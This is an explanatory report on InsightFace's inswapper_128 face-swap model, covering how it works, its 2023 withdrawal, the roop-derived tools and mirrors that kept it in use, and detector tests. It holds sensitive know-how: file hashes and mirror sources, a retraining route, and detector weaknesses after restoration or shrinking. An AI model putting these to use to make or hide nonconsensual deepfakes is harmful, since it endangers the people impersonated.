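# InsightFace's withdrawal of the inswapper face-swap model and its continued spread

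## How the inswapper model works and how roop made it popular

inswapper_128.onnx is a face-swap model. It replaces the face in an image or video with another person's while keeping the original pose, expression and lighting, and it needs only one photograph of the new face. InsightFace, an open-source face-analysis project, released the model in November 2022. The next year InsightFace took down its published example and pointed users to its own hosted service. Copies of the file stayed on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code, and the model still runs inside many tools for making deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos of real people). Much of its popularity goes back to roop, a free program that appeared on GitHub in May 2023.

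### The release and its terms

Jia Guo and Jiankang Deng are the main maintainers of InsightFace, a toolbox that finds faces in pictures, aligns them and recognises whose they are. The project first became known for face recognition. Deng, Guo and colleagues published ArcFace, a method of training recognition networks, in 2019, and in October 2021 InsightFace announced first place on the visa track of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's face-recognition tests.

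A model like inswapper comes as code plus weights. The code loads the pictures, prepares them and passes them to the network. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and anyone who has the weights file can copy and run it. ONNX, a common format for such files, stores the weights with a description of the network's layers, so any software that reads ONNX can run the model offline. The inswapper file is about 554 MB. The 128 in its name means that it works on face crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

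InsightFace first offered face swapping on 22 September 2022 as a web demo, which let people use the model while the weights stayed on the operator's server. On 28 November 2022 it announced "single line code for facial identity swapping" in version 0.7 of its Python package. The accompanying example linked to the weights on Google Drive, so users could now download the model itself. InsightFace described the function as "subject agnostic identity transfer", meaning that one model works for any pair of people. It later marked the example ["temporarily removed"], according to an older copy of its README.

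InsightFace released its code under the MIT License, which permits commercial use, but offered its models for non-commercial research only. That restriction covered both models that users downloaded by hand and those that the Python package downloaded automatically. A company could therefore build a product on the code but needed separate permission to use the model weights. It was also unclear whether swapping faces for fun counted as research. The restriction was purely legal, since the model file would run for anyone who had it.

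Sources disagree on whether the model is open source. InsightFace calls it "the de facto standard for open-source face swapping" in its current sales material, *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing*. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) calls it closed-source and points to the lack of detailed specifications. Each label is partly right, because InsightFace published the weights and the code for running them but not the training method. The weights are what matter for a recall, meaning an attempt to end the use of a model already released, because users need nothing from the training process to make a swap.

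### One swap, step by step

A swap needs a source picture, which shows the wanted face, and a target picture, which will receive it. A detector from InsightFace's buffalo_l pack, a bundle of face-analysis models, finds the faces in both and marks landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the target picture until the landmarks sit at standard positions, and cuts out a square of 128 by 128 pixels around the face. The network therefore always receives a face of about the same size in about the same place.

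The recognition model in buffalo_l turns the source face into a face embedding, a list of numbers that represents whose face it is. The source photograph's pixels never enter the swap network. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a study of how text-to-image models memorise people's identities, used the same recognition model, a ResNet-50-type network that outputs 512 numbers. Training with ArcFace makes embeddings point in similar directions for the same person and further apart for different people. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

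More detail comes from somanchiu, in *ReSwapper*, an independent attempt to reproduce inswapper, whose network structure anyone can inspect in the ONNX file. The software scales the embedding e to length 1, multiplies it by a matrix M that sits inside the weights file, and scales the product to length 1 again:

z = eM / ‖eM‖

The network takes this vector z and the aligned target crop as inputs. Embeddings from other recognition models do not work, even if they have 512 numbers, because each model maps faces to vectors differently. InsightFace warned users that with anything but buffalo_l "the result will be not normal".

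For the generation of the new face, the main public description is a blog post, InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping*. An encoder compresses the target crop into feature maps, grids of numbers that carry the pose, expression and lighting. The network then mixes in the identity by adaptive instance normalisation. In its general form, this technique takes each feature map x, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a new scale s and offset b that depend on the identity vector:

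s(z) · (x − μ) / σ + b(z)

The overall statistics of each map now follow the source person, while its layout, such as the position of the mouth, still follows the target. A decoder turns the result back into a picture. InsightFace describes the output as "at high resolution", which fits the 512-pixel variants in the same post better than the 128-pixel model.

The model outputs a small square face in the standard position. Rotation, scaling and shifting are reversible, so the software undoes them and pastes the new face where the old one was. In its example, InsightFace gave every face in a picture the identity of "Ross" and showed both the model's direct outputs and the picture after pasting. For video, a tool repeats the process on each frame. One minute of video at 30 frames a second takes 1,800 swaps, which can all use the same source embedding.

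### Why one photograph is enough

Older tools had to learn each face separately. DeepFaceLab, open-source from 2018 and later removed from GitHub, handles one pair of people at a time. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) divides the process into extraction, training and conversion. Extraction collects aligned faces from a video of each person. In the simpler of the tool's two designs, training then fits a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each person. The encoder learns to express any of the collected faces in a common code, and each decoder learns to draw its own person from that code. In conversion, the user encodes the face in the destination video and decodes it with the source person's decoder, which draws the source person with the destination person's expression.

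Such a system can learn the source person's appearance only from footage of that person. Pirogov and Artemev write that a training set often contains tens of thousands of photographs. InsightFace puts the number at hundreds or thousands for the early methods, with hours to days of training for each pair. These figures are closer than they look, since three minutes of ordinary video contain more than 5,000 frames. Even for a quick comparison at a lightweight setting of 96 by 96 pixels, Petrov and colleagues allowed about three hours of training on one graphics card.

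Inswapper's training happens before release, so a new person requires no further training. The recognition model was trained on some 12 million images of about 600,000 people, and the swap network learned to draw a face from any embedding it receives. One photograph of the new person supplies the embedding, and a second would give nearly the same one.

The process loses some quality because 512 numbers cannot record every mole and wrinkle. Pirogov and Artemev, who work at the identity-verification company Sumsub, consider the results of single-photograph tools less refined than DeepFaceLab's. They also observe that DeepFaceLab needed a full set of photographs, which limited its use on people who were not public figures. Inswapper needs only one photograph, so a private individual's profile picture is enough.

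SimSwap, an open-source model from 2020, could already swap faces without training for each person, although InsightFace's blog post presents inswapper's abilities as the project's own breakthrough. SimSwap also worked at higher resolutions, 224 and 512 pixels, so working from one photograph cannot by itself explain why inswapper overtook it. Pirogov and Artemev attribute inswapper's popularity to its simplicity and ease of use.

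### What the low resolution costs

A crop of 128 by 128 pixels has one-sixteenth as many pixels as a face that fills a 512-by-512 area of a photograph or video frame. The software has to stretch the smaller face to fit, which adds no detail, so the new face looks soft against sharp hair and clothing. The loss of detail hardly matters in a distant shot, where the face is small anyway.

Many tools therefore run a second model over the swapped face. Two popular choices are GPEN and CodeFormer, face-restoration models that people also use to repair old photographs. GPEN converts the blurred face into a compact code and draws a sharp, realistic face from it. CodeFormer relies on a learned "codebook" of facial features. Both models invent plausible skin texture and eyelashes instead of reproducing the source person's own. DeepFaceLab also sharpens swapped faces, a step Petrov and colleagues called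 indispensable because the faces tend to come out smooth. According to Ecosyste.ms' *inswapper*, a GitHub project that began on 28 June 2023 combined InsightFace's model with restoration in a "one-click" tool.

Restoration hides much of the weakness. Pirogov and Artemev ran GPEN on inswapper's output and judged the results visually comparable to real samples, though they based this on side-by-side pictures, not a test with viewers. They also tried six automatic detectors on more than 500,000 fake images from inswapper and SimSwap. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60% on AUC, a measure of accuracy where guessing gives 50%.

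### Roop, from launch to discontinuation

From November 2022, anyone comfortable with Python could use InsightFace's example. Roop let people use the same model without writing code. Its developer, Somdev Sangwan (s0md3v on GitHub), made the first commit, or saved version, on 28 May 2023. In the README on the project's front page, s0md3v (2023) promised: "You only need one image of the desired face. No dataset, no training." The user picked a face and a target video in a small window and clicked Start.

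Roop had no swap model of its own, and s0md3v credited InsightFace for the library and models. Roop fetched some models automatically, but users had to download one file by hand. At midday on 29 May s0md3v gave a single link for it, and by that evening had added links to three copies hosted elsewhere. s0md3v did not name the file in the README, but it was almost certainly inswapper_128.onnx, because the automatic downloads came to about 300 MB, too little to include it. s0md3v did name the inswapper file in *sd webui roop*, a sister project that extended the image generator Stable Diffusion, and advised users there to switch on face restoration.

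Roop spread at once on GitHub, where users "star" a project to bookmark it and "fork" it to make a separate copy that they can change. It led the newly featured projects in Changelog Nightly's *roop, YouTube-Bot, SkinSFortnite-AltiumWare, TikTok-Bot, Insta-Bot and more!* (2023) on 29 May, with 1,673 stars, 1,307 of them from that day. By 1 June it had 6,808 stars and 760 forks, according to Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023), and two days later Tech Garden listed 8,034 stars and 903 forks. By mid-2025 it had 30,054 stars and 6,814 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *s0md3v/roop*. Stars measure attention rather than use, and many forks contain no changes. Pirogov and Artemev also report that users of online forums commonly call the inswapper model itself "roop".

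The first README had no warning about misuse. For the Stable Diffusion extension, s0md3v acknowledged "possible unethical" applications, asked users to get consent from real people, and described a built-in check that stopped the program from working on inappropriate media. The developer added that the project might shut down or watermark its output if the law required it. Roop's own README later included a similar disclaimer that mentioned measures against nudity. These safeguards were part of the surrounding program, so they did not restrict other software that ran the same weights file. Roop's GPL licence did not cover the model either, and s0md3v told users that third-party models kept their own terms.

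s0md3v stopped working on the project for a different reason, explained in *Roop*. While s0md3v was on a break in July and August 2023, another developer with write access put a "problematic video" into the project's documentation. It went unnoticed for two weeks, until someone contacted s0md3v about the project. s0md3v called this "a complete breach of trust" and said they no longer had "the interest or time" to oversee software "with such ethical issues". The statement does not identify the other developer, describe the video or give a date for the decision to stop. A GitHub fork of *Roop* preserves the same wording.

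A later version of the README, which Ecosyste.ms recorded in May 2025, leaves out the video, the breach of trust and the ethical issues, and keeps only the lack of interest or time. According to both versions, users can still run the software but will get no more updates. Other developers continued the work in forks and successor programs.

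## What InsightFace withdrew in 2023 and what it has licensed since

InsightFace withdrew inswapper by moving its demo to a new service and giving users a short notice, and only the move has a firm date. On 1 April 2023, eight weeks before roop appeared, InsightFace announced in its changelog, "We move the swapping demo to Discord bot". Discord is a chat platform, and a bot is an automated account there that carries out users' commands. InsightFace had run the demo on the web since September 2022. It gave no reason for the change, and it kept the older changelog entry that directed users to the downloadable example.

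The bot, InsightFaceSwap, could edit pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. According to Future Tools' *Picsi.AI*, a directory entry for the service, users registered a photograph of a face under a name, then told the bot to put that face on a target picture. They could also register a "numpy feature", apparently a saved face embedding, instead of a photograph. Other commands listed or deleted the registered faces. The service was for "research and legal AI creation purposes only".

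In August 2023 the bot was free, according to Dataconomy's *You can be whoever you want with the InsightFaceSwap Discord bot* (2023). Future Tools also mentions paid options with higher usage limits.

The weights behind the bot stayed on InsightFace's servers, so the company could limit use, charge for it or block users. It had no such control over people who had downloaded inswapper_128.onnx. The bot also ran a better model than the one in circulation. On the Hugging Face page for *innswap*, a copy of the old model, Dullson regretted that the newer, higher-resolution version was "gated behind a discord bot".

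### The notice and its date

At some point after the move, InsightFace put a two-sentence notice at the top of the README for the downloadable example: "Please use our discord web demo instead. This python example is temporarily removed." InsightFace did not explain the removal, say when the example would return, or ask anyone to delete the model or stop using it.

The notice applied to the example code, not the weights. Further down the same README, InsightFace still told users to download inswapper_128.onnx from Google Drive. It is unclear whether that link still worked.

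The notice is undated. It refers to the Discord service, so it almost certainly dates from 1 April 2023 or later. InsightFace had replaced it by 11 August 2024, the date of the last change to the example's folder. The usual date of 2023 fits this range, but so would early 2024.

In the replacement notice, InsightFace directed users to "our Picsi.Ai face swapping product" for higher resolution and described the model and code as "no longer maintained". Picsi.Ai is the company's consumer brand, which covers the Discord bot and later its phone and desktop apps. The new wording dropped the suggestion that the example might come back. "No longer maintained" meant only that InsightFace would stop fixing problems, since people can keep using unmaintained software. The folder with this second notice still contained a file that InsightFace had last changed well before the notice, in an edit labelled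 "fix inswapper_main". The file was probably the example program, which would mean that the code InsightFace had described as removed was still there or had been restored.

### The reasons on record

The only reason InsightFace gave in either notice for using something else was Picsi.Ai's higher resolution. The company is not known to have said that misuse led to the withdrawal, although people often give that explanation.

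The closest thing to a source for it is *Faceoff*, a blog post by an outside developer, The Big Laskowski, about a face-swap program built on inswapper. The blogger writes that the model's release on GitHub attracted "an influx of spammers", that the developers therefore moved the advanced version to Discord, "a more controlled environment", and that the original file then disappeared from GitHub. The blogger cites no evidence for this. "Spammers" could mean people who flooded the project's pages with messages, rather than people who made harmful deepfakes. The blogger discusses deepfakes and consent later in the post but does not connect them with the removal. The post also seems to be wrong about where the file was, because InsightFace's README linked to Google Drive.

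Companies that stopped hosting the model have pointed to its licence. RunDiffusion, which rents out computers for AI image generation, told customers that it could no longer host inswapper_128 or download it for them because of "licensing and commercial use restrictions". It still allowed customers to upload the file themselves, which suggests that harmful use was not its concern. When Hugging Face disabled one copy, its notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, cited a request from the model's author and the lack of a redistribution licence.

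InsightFace has since written about the model's history without mentioning the withdrawal. In a September 2025 blog post on face swapping, the company credited inswapper_128 with inspiring roop and two successors, ReActor and FaceFusion, which "lowered barriers to entry". It listed nonconsensual pornography, fraud and misinformation among the dangers of face swapping in general. The company timeline in *Pioneering Face AI Since 2018* also omits the withdrawal, and its dates are unreliable. It puts the model's release in 2021, but InsightFace's software changelog dates it to November 2022.

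### Newer models that users cannot download

InsightFace sells access to two of its later face-swap models, Dax and Evi, only through an API, which lets a customer's software send pictures to InsightFace's servers and receive the results. The company states in *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* that it does not offer either model "as downloadable model weights". It recommends Dax for fine detail in skin and lighting, and Evi, the newer model, for the closest likeness to the source person.

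A third model, inswapper-512-live, runs on the user's own device. InsightFace released it inside an iOS app on 18 August 2025 and a macOS app on 18 November 2025, according to deepinsight's *inswapper-512-live*, a page on InsightFace's GitHub account. The apps can swap faces live through a phone camera or webcam. The weights leave InsightFace's servers, but inside a finished app rather than as a separate file for other developers to build on. The GitHub page describes the model and links to the apps, and its terms allow only academic use and personal testing.

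The same page compares the models on three scores from 0 to 100. To score likeness, InsightFace used another developer's recognition model to compute the cosine similarity between the source face and the result. Realism combines human ratings with automatic measures of image quality. The third score measures how well the swapped face keeps the target's pose, gaze and expression.

| Model | How InsightFace offers it | Likeness | Realism | Pose, gaze and expression |
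|---|---|---|---|---|
| inswapper_128 | Non-commercial research, or a paid commercial licence | 86.9 | 63.3 | 78.8 |
| inswapper-512-live (base version) | Inside its iOS and macOS apps | 87.0 | 73.7 | 80.1 |
| Dax | API | 92.5 | 86.0 | 81.5 |

These are the seller's own tests, on a few hundred faces, and deepinsight warns that the numbers may change as it adds test data. Still, they suggest what InsightFace withheld from public release. Dax's largest advantage over the old model is in realism, where a 128-pixel model is likely to do badly. The live model matches the old one on likeness with far less computation. It has 9.5 million parameters, or learned numbers, against 138.3 million for inswapper_128. At four bytes each, the older model's parameters account for almost all of its 554 MB file.

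### Selling rights to the old model

InsightFace also advertised commercial licenses for the model it had stopped maintaining. On an earlier sales page, *Models Commercial Licensing*, it invited companies to "legally deploy the popular inswapper_128 model" in their products, and offered Dax and inswapper-512-live to partners who wanted something better. The word "legally" suggests that InsightFace expected some customers to have the file already, in which case they would be paying only for permission to use it.

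By 2026 InsightFace was using the old model in its advertising. The company calls it the "de facto standard" and credits it with the best results, then presents its private models as an improvement. In *Face Analysis Services & Licensing for Enterprise*, InsightFace still limits free use to non-commercial purposes and asks commercial users to contact it for a licence, which it prices for each customer. It also sells software that detects deepfakes, including face swaps.

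It is less clear whether InsightFace itself distributes the file again. Beside its sales pitch, InsightFace publishes a short sample program and tells developers to "fetch inswapper_128.onnx". The program includes the filename but no address for downloading it, so a developer would need to have a copy or find one.

InsightFace's desktop program, released on 23 May 2026, is also ambiguous. It can swap faces in images and video, but only "when a compatible swap model is configured", according to its guide. The program does not download models automatically. Users can choose from swap models already on their computer, and the documentation lists five model packs, none of which contains inswapper. The download menu offers GFPGAN, another developer's face-restoration model. The menu takes its list from InsightFace's current GitHub releases, so the company could add a swap model later without changing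 the program. On this evidence, InsightFace supports and promotes the use of inswapper_128 but has not clearly resumed distributing the file publicly.

### Use-case review and banned uses

Companies that want a commercial licence or API access must first pass a review. InsightFace looks at the intended use, the setting and the people who will use the product, according to InsightFace's *Trust, Privacy & Responsible Face AI*. It can withdraw its authorisation if a customer's use departs materially from what the two sides agreed. It refuses to authorise face swapping for:

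- fraud, identity theft or attempts to defeat identity checks
- impersonation of real people without their explicit, verifiable consent
- harassment, bullying, defamation, or content meant to humiliate or threaten someone
- nonconsensual intimate imagery, including synthetic images
- unauthorised replacement of the faces of private individuals, minors or vulnerable people
- misleading political content, such as invented statements by public figures or attempts to manipulate elections

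InsightFace's *Responsible Face Swap API Usage for Commercial Applications* describes the company's approach as "reviewed access, not open access" and acknowledges that the model behind a good consumer product "can be misused". The company would normally approve uses such as film work with the actors' consent and apps that let people put a face on their own photographs. It advises customers to keep proof of consent, restrict which pictures users can swap faces onto, consider marking the output as synthetic, and give people a way to report abuse. It also says these precautions make business sense because large buyers ask about them and products without good answers tend to get stuck in legal review.

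The review gives InsightFace much more control over Dax and Evi than over inswapper_128. The company can cut off an API customer who breaks the rules. If a customer with the inswapper_128 file breaks them, InsightFace can cancel the licence and perhaps sue, but the file will still work. People who use a copy without asking for a licence never go through the review.

### Misuse or commercial interest

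More evidence supports the commercial explanation. In both notices InsightFace directed users to its own service, which later began charging heavier users. The company kept its better models off the download sites and later sold rights to the old one. InsightFace says Picsi.Ai now has more than a million users. Still, none of this proves what the company intended in 2023, when the bot was free and businesses already needed permission to use the model.

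The evidence that InsightFace withdrew the model over misuse comes mostly from later documents. The uses it bans closely match the harms that people associate with deepfakes, and the company plainly values being able to turn customers away. But these are rules for its present business, and InsightFace does not present them as an explanation for the withdrawal. It also praised roop for making the model easier to use and published sample code for running it, which would be unlikely if it had withdrawn the model as too dangerous.

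Roop's sudden popularity cannot have caused the move to Discord, because roop did not yet exist. It could have prompted the README notice, which may have come weeks or months later. People may have misused the original example before April 2023, but the only account of trouble in that period is the blogger's unsourced remark about spammers. If that remark is accurate, InsightFace may only have wanted fewer people asking for help with a free demo.

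The two motives are compatible, because keeping a model on its own servers lets InsightFace charge for each use and refuse customers who want to make nonconsensual intimate imagery.

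## How copies and dependent tools kept the model in use

On 2 June 2023, five days after s0md3v's first commit to roop, a Hugging Face user uploaded inswapper_128.onnx and listed its licence as "unknown". This is the earliest dated mirror (a copy uploaded by someone other than the developer) known on the site. Other mirrors probably already existed elsewhere, since s0md3v had linked to three copies on 29 May.

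Hugging Face's records show more copies that year, with uploads on 5 July and 18 November and new repositories on 12 and 27 September. Another repository was last changed on 19 September. A further copy appeared in November 2024, and mirrors were still online in May and August 2026. The number of people who downloaded them is unknown because Hugging Face does not track downloads for several of these pages.

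Some people used a mirror without downloading anything, through Spaces, which are small web apps that Hugging Face hosts. Developers had connected 35 Spaces to a single copy of the model, including one called "nsfw-face-swap". Many of the apps share a name, such as "roop" or "face_integr", which suggests that users copied one another's apps.

The licence labels on these mirrors are unreliable because uploaders choose them. Different uploaders have listed the same weights under the MIT License, the Open Software License 3.0, an unspecified Creative Commons licence and OpenRAIL, a family of AI licences that forbid listed harmful uses. InsightFace released the model under none of these licences. It allowed only non-commercial research, and an uploader who does not own the model cannot grant wider rights. The MIT label may come from confusion with InsightFace's MIT-licensed code.

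### Identical files and altered ones

File hashes show which mirrors hold the same file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Gourieff, the developer of the face-swap extension *ReActor*, publishes hashes so that users can check model files from untrusted sources. The hash of inswapper_128.onnx, computed with the standard SHA-256 method, begins e4a3f08c. Three uploads on Hugging Face have exactly this hash and a size of 554,253,681 bytes.

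According to the record of the third upload, the file came from a folder inside an installation of ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows. The uploader had evidently copied the weights from a face-swap setup, so anyone with such a tool installed can upload another copy.

Filenames are a poorer guide. Another user recorded the same hash for a file called roopVideoFace_v10.onnx, which a search for "inswapper" would miss.

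A search by hash would miss altered versions. Patil's full-size copy and the November 2024 mirror have the same hash, which begins 0fa95f16. At 555,302,286 bytes, this file is 1,048,605 bytes larger than the common version. The difference is almost exactly the size of one 512-by-512 matrix at four bytes a number, so someone probably saved the model again with an extra matrix, without retraining it. Patil also uploaded a 278 MB half-precision version, which stores each number in two bytes instead of four and has a third hash.

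### How a tool finds its weights

Face-swap programs usually come without the 554 MB weights file. Either the installer fetches the file from an address in the program's code, or the developer tells users where to get it. If the file disappears from that address, new installations fail, but existing ones keep working because the weights are already on the user's disk. The developer can then fix new installations by changing the address.

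xaviviro's *Refacer*, a program inspired by roop that swaps several faces at once, still directs users to a repository that Hugging Face has since disabled. Anyone who follows those instructions gets no model, although the program would accept the same file from another source. By contrast, the instructions for haofanwang's *inswapper*, a one-click face-swapping and restoration tool from June 2023, lead to a copy that the face-swap project FaceFusion holds.

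Gourieff made the change for ReActor. The release notes list "New URL for the main model file" without explanation. Gourieff also keeps a 554 MB copy in ReActor's file store on Hugging Face, which dates from around the end of 2023. In the store's file list, Gourieff links the model to FaceFusion's copy on GitHub. The whole store is labeled MIT, but Gourieff tells ReActor users that InsightFace's models are for non-commercial research only.

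Other developers automate the process. Uni-Face, a program for swapping faces in batches, downloads its models from its own mirror and checks them against stored hashes. Another mirror, *FaceFusion Assets Mirror*, holds model files for an installation script, and its uploader gave the reason as "stability and ease of installation". Mirroring is an ordinary precaution against broken links, and each developer who does it adds another copy.

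### The programs that followed roop

C0untFloyd extended roop in *roop unleashed*, which let users choose several faces at once, process files in batches and preview a swap before running it on a whole video. Users could also keep an object in front of the face visible by typing a description of it. C0untFloyd moved the program to a browser interface in August 2023 and added a mode for virtual-reality footage in January 2024.

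C0untFloyd advertised the program as "Uncensored Deepfakes", while asking users to get consent from real people and label the results. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (Dehghani and Saberi, 2025) lists it among the tools that let people with limited technical skills make realistic deepfakes. Another user later re-hosted the code, "saved for posterity", as *roop-floyd* with quick installers.

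ReActor works inside programs for Stable Diffusion. A user can generate a picture from a text description and have ReActor put a real person's face on it, so the user doesn't need a target photograph. It can also save a face as a small "face model" file or blend several faces into one. It can run without a graphics card.

Gourieff deliberately left out a filter for sexual content, arguing that "mature-minded people" can judge for themselves and that a filter would not help the others. Yet the disclaimer, which echoes s0md3v's, commits the developers to "preventative measures" against unethical uses. ReActor's users promise not to harm anyone, but the software does not enforce that promise.

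FaceFusion comes from the same line of projects and has become one of the most capable. WaveSpeed's *Open Source Face Swap Software* (2026), a guide from an AI vendor, recommends it for most purposes and reports more than 26,000 GitHub stars. FaceFusion has a graphical interface and can also process batches without it. It also took a different approach to sexual content by including three models for detecting it in *models-3.3.0*, a collection of weights.

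Face swaps can now run on a phone. According to *FaceFusion Mobile model sets*, the Android version runs entirely on the device and takes about 75 milliseconds per video frame on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, or about 13 frames a second. It uses a newer swap model instead of inswapper. The app will not start without its content checker and saves nothing that the checker flags. However, the checker screens for sexual material, so it would pass a clothed fake made for a scam, and it cannot detect whether the person pictured consented.

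### Deep-Live-Cam

Kenneth Estanislao, known on GitHub as hacksider, created Deep-Live-Cam in September 2023. It swaps faces on a live webcam feed, so a user can appear as someone else during a video call. In August 2024, clips of people using it to imitate Elon Musk and George Clooney spread on social media, and the project briefly reached the top of GitHub's trending list, as TechSpot reported. One user wrote that installation had taken five minutes. Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* identifies inswapper as the model that performs the swap and GFPGAN as the one that cleans up the result.

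Interest in Deep-Live-Cam kept growing after the news coverage. It had 39,728 stars and 5,810 forks in November 2024. Two years later, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hacksider/Deep-Live-Cam*, it had 14,329 forks and 98,186 stars, more than three times as many stars as roop. In the past year, 32 people made 138 commits, the latest on 8 November 2026. The program still requires version 0.7.3 of InsightFace's Python package, part of the 0.7 series that introduced face swapping in 2022, as well as a package for detecting nudity.

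InsightFace may have tried to limit publicity for such tools. Biometric Update mentions allegations on a Reddit forum in late 2023 that the company had filed copyright complaints against YouTube videos about roop and ReActor. The article does not confirm the allegations.

### Substitute models

People who cannot get inswapper, or want better quality, have alternatives. FaceFusion offers three variants of its own hyperswap model, each 403 MB, that work at 256 by 256 pixels, four times as many pixels as inswapper. Gourieff added support for them in a later version of ReActor, with a side-by-side comparison of inswapper, hyperswap and ReSwapper, according to NewReleases' *Gourieff/ComfyUI-ReActor v0.6.2*. SimSwap also remains available.

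These models do not solve the licensing problem. RunDiffusion, which stopped supplying inswapper to its customers, suggests FaceFusion's alternatives. But Uni-Face's maintainers list both SimSwap and the hyperswap series as limited to non-commercial research, the same restriction InsightFace placed on inswapper.

ReSwapper is somanchiu's attempt to rebuild inswapper. somanchiu copied the network's structure from the ONNX file. InsightFace never published the model's loss functions, the formulas that measure a network's error during training, so somanchiu chose likely ones from research papers. somanchiu recommends training with source and target faces from FFHQ, a public collection of portraits, and using inswapper's output as the example of a correct swap. ReSwapper therefore learns to imitate inswapper rather than reproducing how InsightFace trained it. It also reuses the matrix M from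 the original weights file, which converts face embeddings into the form the network takes as input.

Training takes little computing power. On a 12 GB RTX 3060, a graphics card for home computers, 50,000 steps take about 12 hours. The longest run that somanchiu shows has 1,019,500 steps, which would take around ten days at that rate. The finished model runs in InsightFace's own swapping code, so a developer can substitute it for inswapper with little work. Anyone who still has inswapper could repeat the process. It is unclear whether InsightFace's licence would cover a model trained this way.

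### Evidence of harm

There is far more evidence that people use these tools than that the tools are tied to particular harms. Biometric Update's examples of Deep-Live-Cam are demonstrations in which a user swaps in the faces of famous people. The article also mentions the Arup fraud, in which an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after someone used a deepfake of a superior to request it. It cites a report by Veriff, an identity-verification company, that people often use face swaps to make pornography. The article does not link the fraud or the pornography to inswapper or Deep-Live-Cam.

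Pirogov and Artemev write that fraudsters particularly favour tools that need no training for each new face, a group that includes inswapper, but they describe no cases. Dehghani and Saberi also discuss blackmail and sexual deepfakes only in general terms, without tracing an incident to *roop unleashed*. The name of the "nsfw-face-swap" app suggests that its developer intended it for sexual content, but does not show whose faces users swapped in or whether those people consented.

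This lack of named cases is weak evidence that inswapper caused little harm, because many programs run the same weights and a victim who finds a fake picture usually cannot tell which model made it.

### How well detectors recognise its output

Automatic detectors only need to recognise a fake, not identify the model that made it. To test six open-source detectors, Pirogov and Artemev took photographs from three public collections: CelebA-HQ (celebrities), Labeled Faces in the Wild (everyday faces) and FairFace (a demographically balanced set). They swapped faces between people of the same gender, and in FairFace also matched age and race.

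The table gives each detector's AUC across all three collections, which is the percentage chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture. Guessing would score 50, and a lower score means that the detector tends to rate real pictures as more suspicious than fakes. The last three columns give the scores for inswapper's fakes after JPEG compression, after shrinking to at most 128 pixels, and after restoration with GPEN.

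| Detector | SimSwap | inswapper | Compressed | Shrunk | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | 79.7 | 80.3 | 90.2 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| SBI | 95.5 | 75.9 | 63.9 | 33.5 | 72.4 |
| CADDM | 78.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| FaceForensics++ | 51.7 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 63.0 | 20.8 |
| RECCE | 56.7 | 56.1 | 60.1 | 38.7 | 68.1 |
| M2TR | 55.3 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 60.8 | 50.6 |

MAT and SBI were the only detectors that scored above 60 on inswapper's unaltered output. SBI, which was trained to find the traces left by blending one face into another, did much better on SimSwap's output. It failed on inswapper's when the images were small, as they often are on video calls and social media.

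MAT's lead is less useful than it looks. It scored 98.8 on everyday faces but 49.8 on celebrities, no better than guessing. On FairFace its AUC was 90.8, yet at its standard cut-off it classified only 50.3% of pictures correctly. Its other scores on that test indicate that it called nearly every picture fake. A user would have to find a better cut-off before relying on it.

The results on altered pictures call for some caution because Pirogov and Artemev compressed, shrank and restored only the fakes. A detector could score well just by detecting the compression, and they suspect MAT did so. The fall in FaceForensics++ to 20.8 after restoration is harder to dismiss, since inswapper users routinely restore the swapped faces. The study covers only still images and detectors with public weights, so it doesn't show how well commercial systems or video-based methods would do.

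## How Hugging Face and GitHub responded

By May 2024 Hugging Face had disabled a copy of inswapper in a repository called deepinsight/inswapper. InsightFace uses the name deepinsight on GitHub, so visitors could easily have taken the copy for an official release. In the notice that replaced the model's page, Hugging Face said that the model's original author had asked for the removal and that the weights "do not specify a redistribution license in the original GitHub repo", reasons unrelated to harm to the people whose faces users swap.

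The account probably belonged to someone outside InsightFace, because it now appears on Hugging Face as deepinsight-unofficial and an author who controlled it could have deleted the files without the platform's help. It is not known who ran it. The author made the request in the repository's discussion section, but Hugging Face's notice did not repeat the author's reasons, which could have been misuse, lost sales or a stranger's use of the project's name.

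InsightFace never licensed uploaders to redistribute the weights, which would justify removing every mirror. But Hugging Face left other copies up, and Uni-Face still listed the model there in August 2026. Hugging Face seems to have treated the request as a complaint about one page, and it is unclear whether InsightFace complained about any others.

Hugging Face also hosts tools more directly linked to sexual images. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) reported that the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on the site and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger sample than those nine. These findings don't directly concern inswapper, but they suggest that Hugging Face does little to screen models for what they can do.

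### From DeepNude to a rule on deepfake tools

GitHub had dealt with copies of a withdrawn program years earlier, in the case of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes. Its creator took it down in June 2019 after a public backlash, but other people put versions of the code on GitHub. GitHub disabled several of them in July, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019). A GitHub spokesperson said the company did not proactively monitor what users posted but did investigate abuse reports. GitHub relied on its ban on "sexually obscene" content, which fit the case awkwardly because software that makes such pictures need not contain any.

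Copies of DeepNude kept appearing on GitHub. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, searched the site for "deepnude" and found 54 results in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024. The group's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* calls this a 20% increase, though it is closer to 26%. Search results are a rough measure, since they can include unrelated projects that mention the name. The group also found that the original DeepNude source code was still available, which is stronger evidence that the 2019 removals had not lasted.

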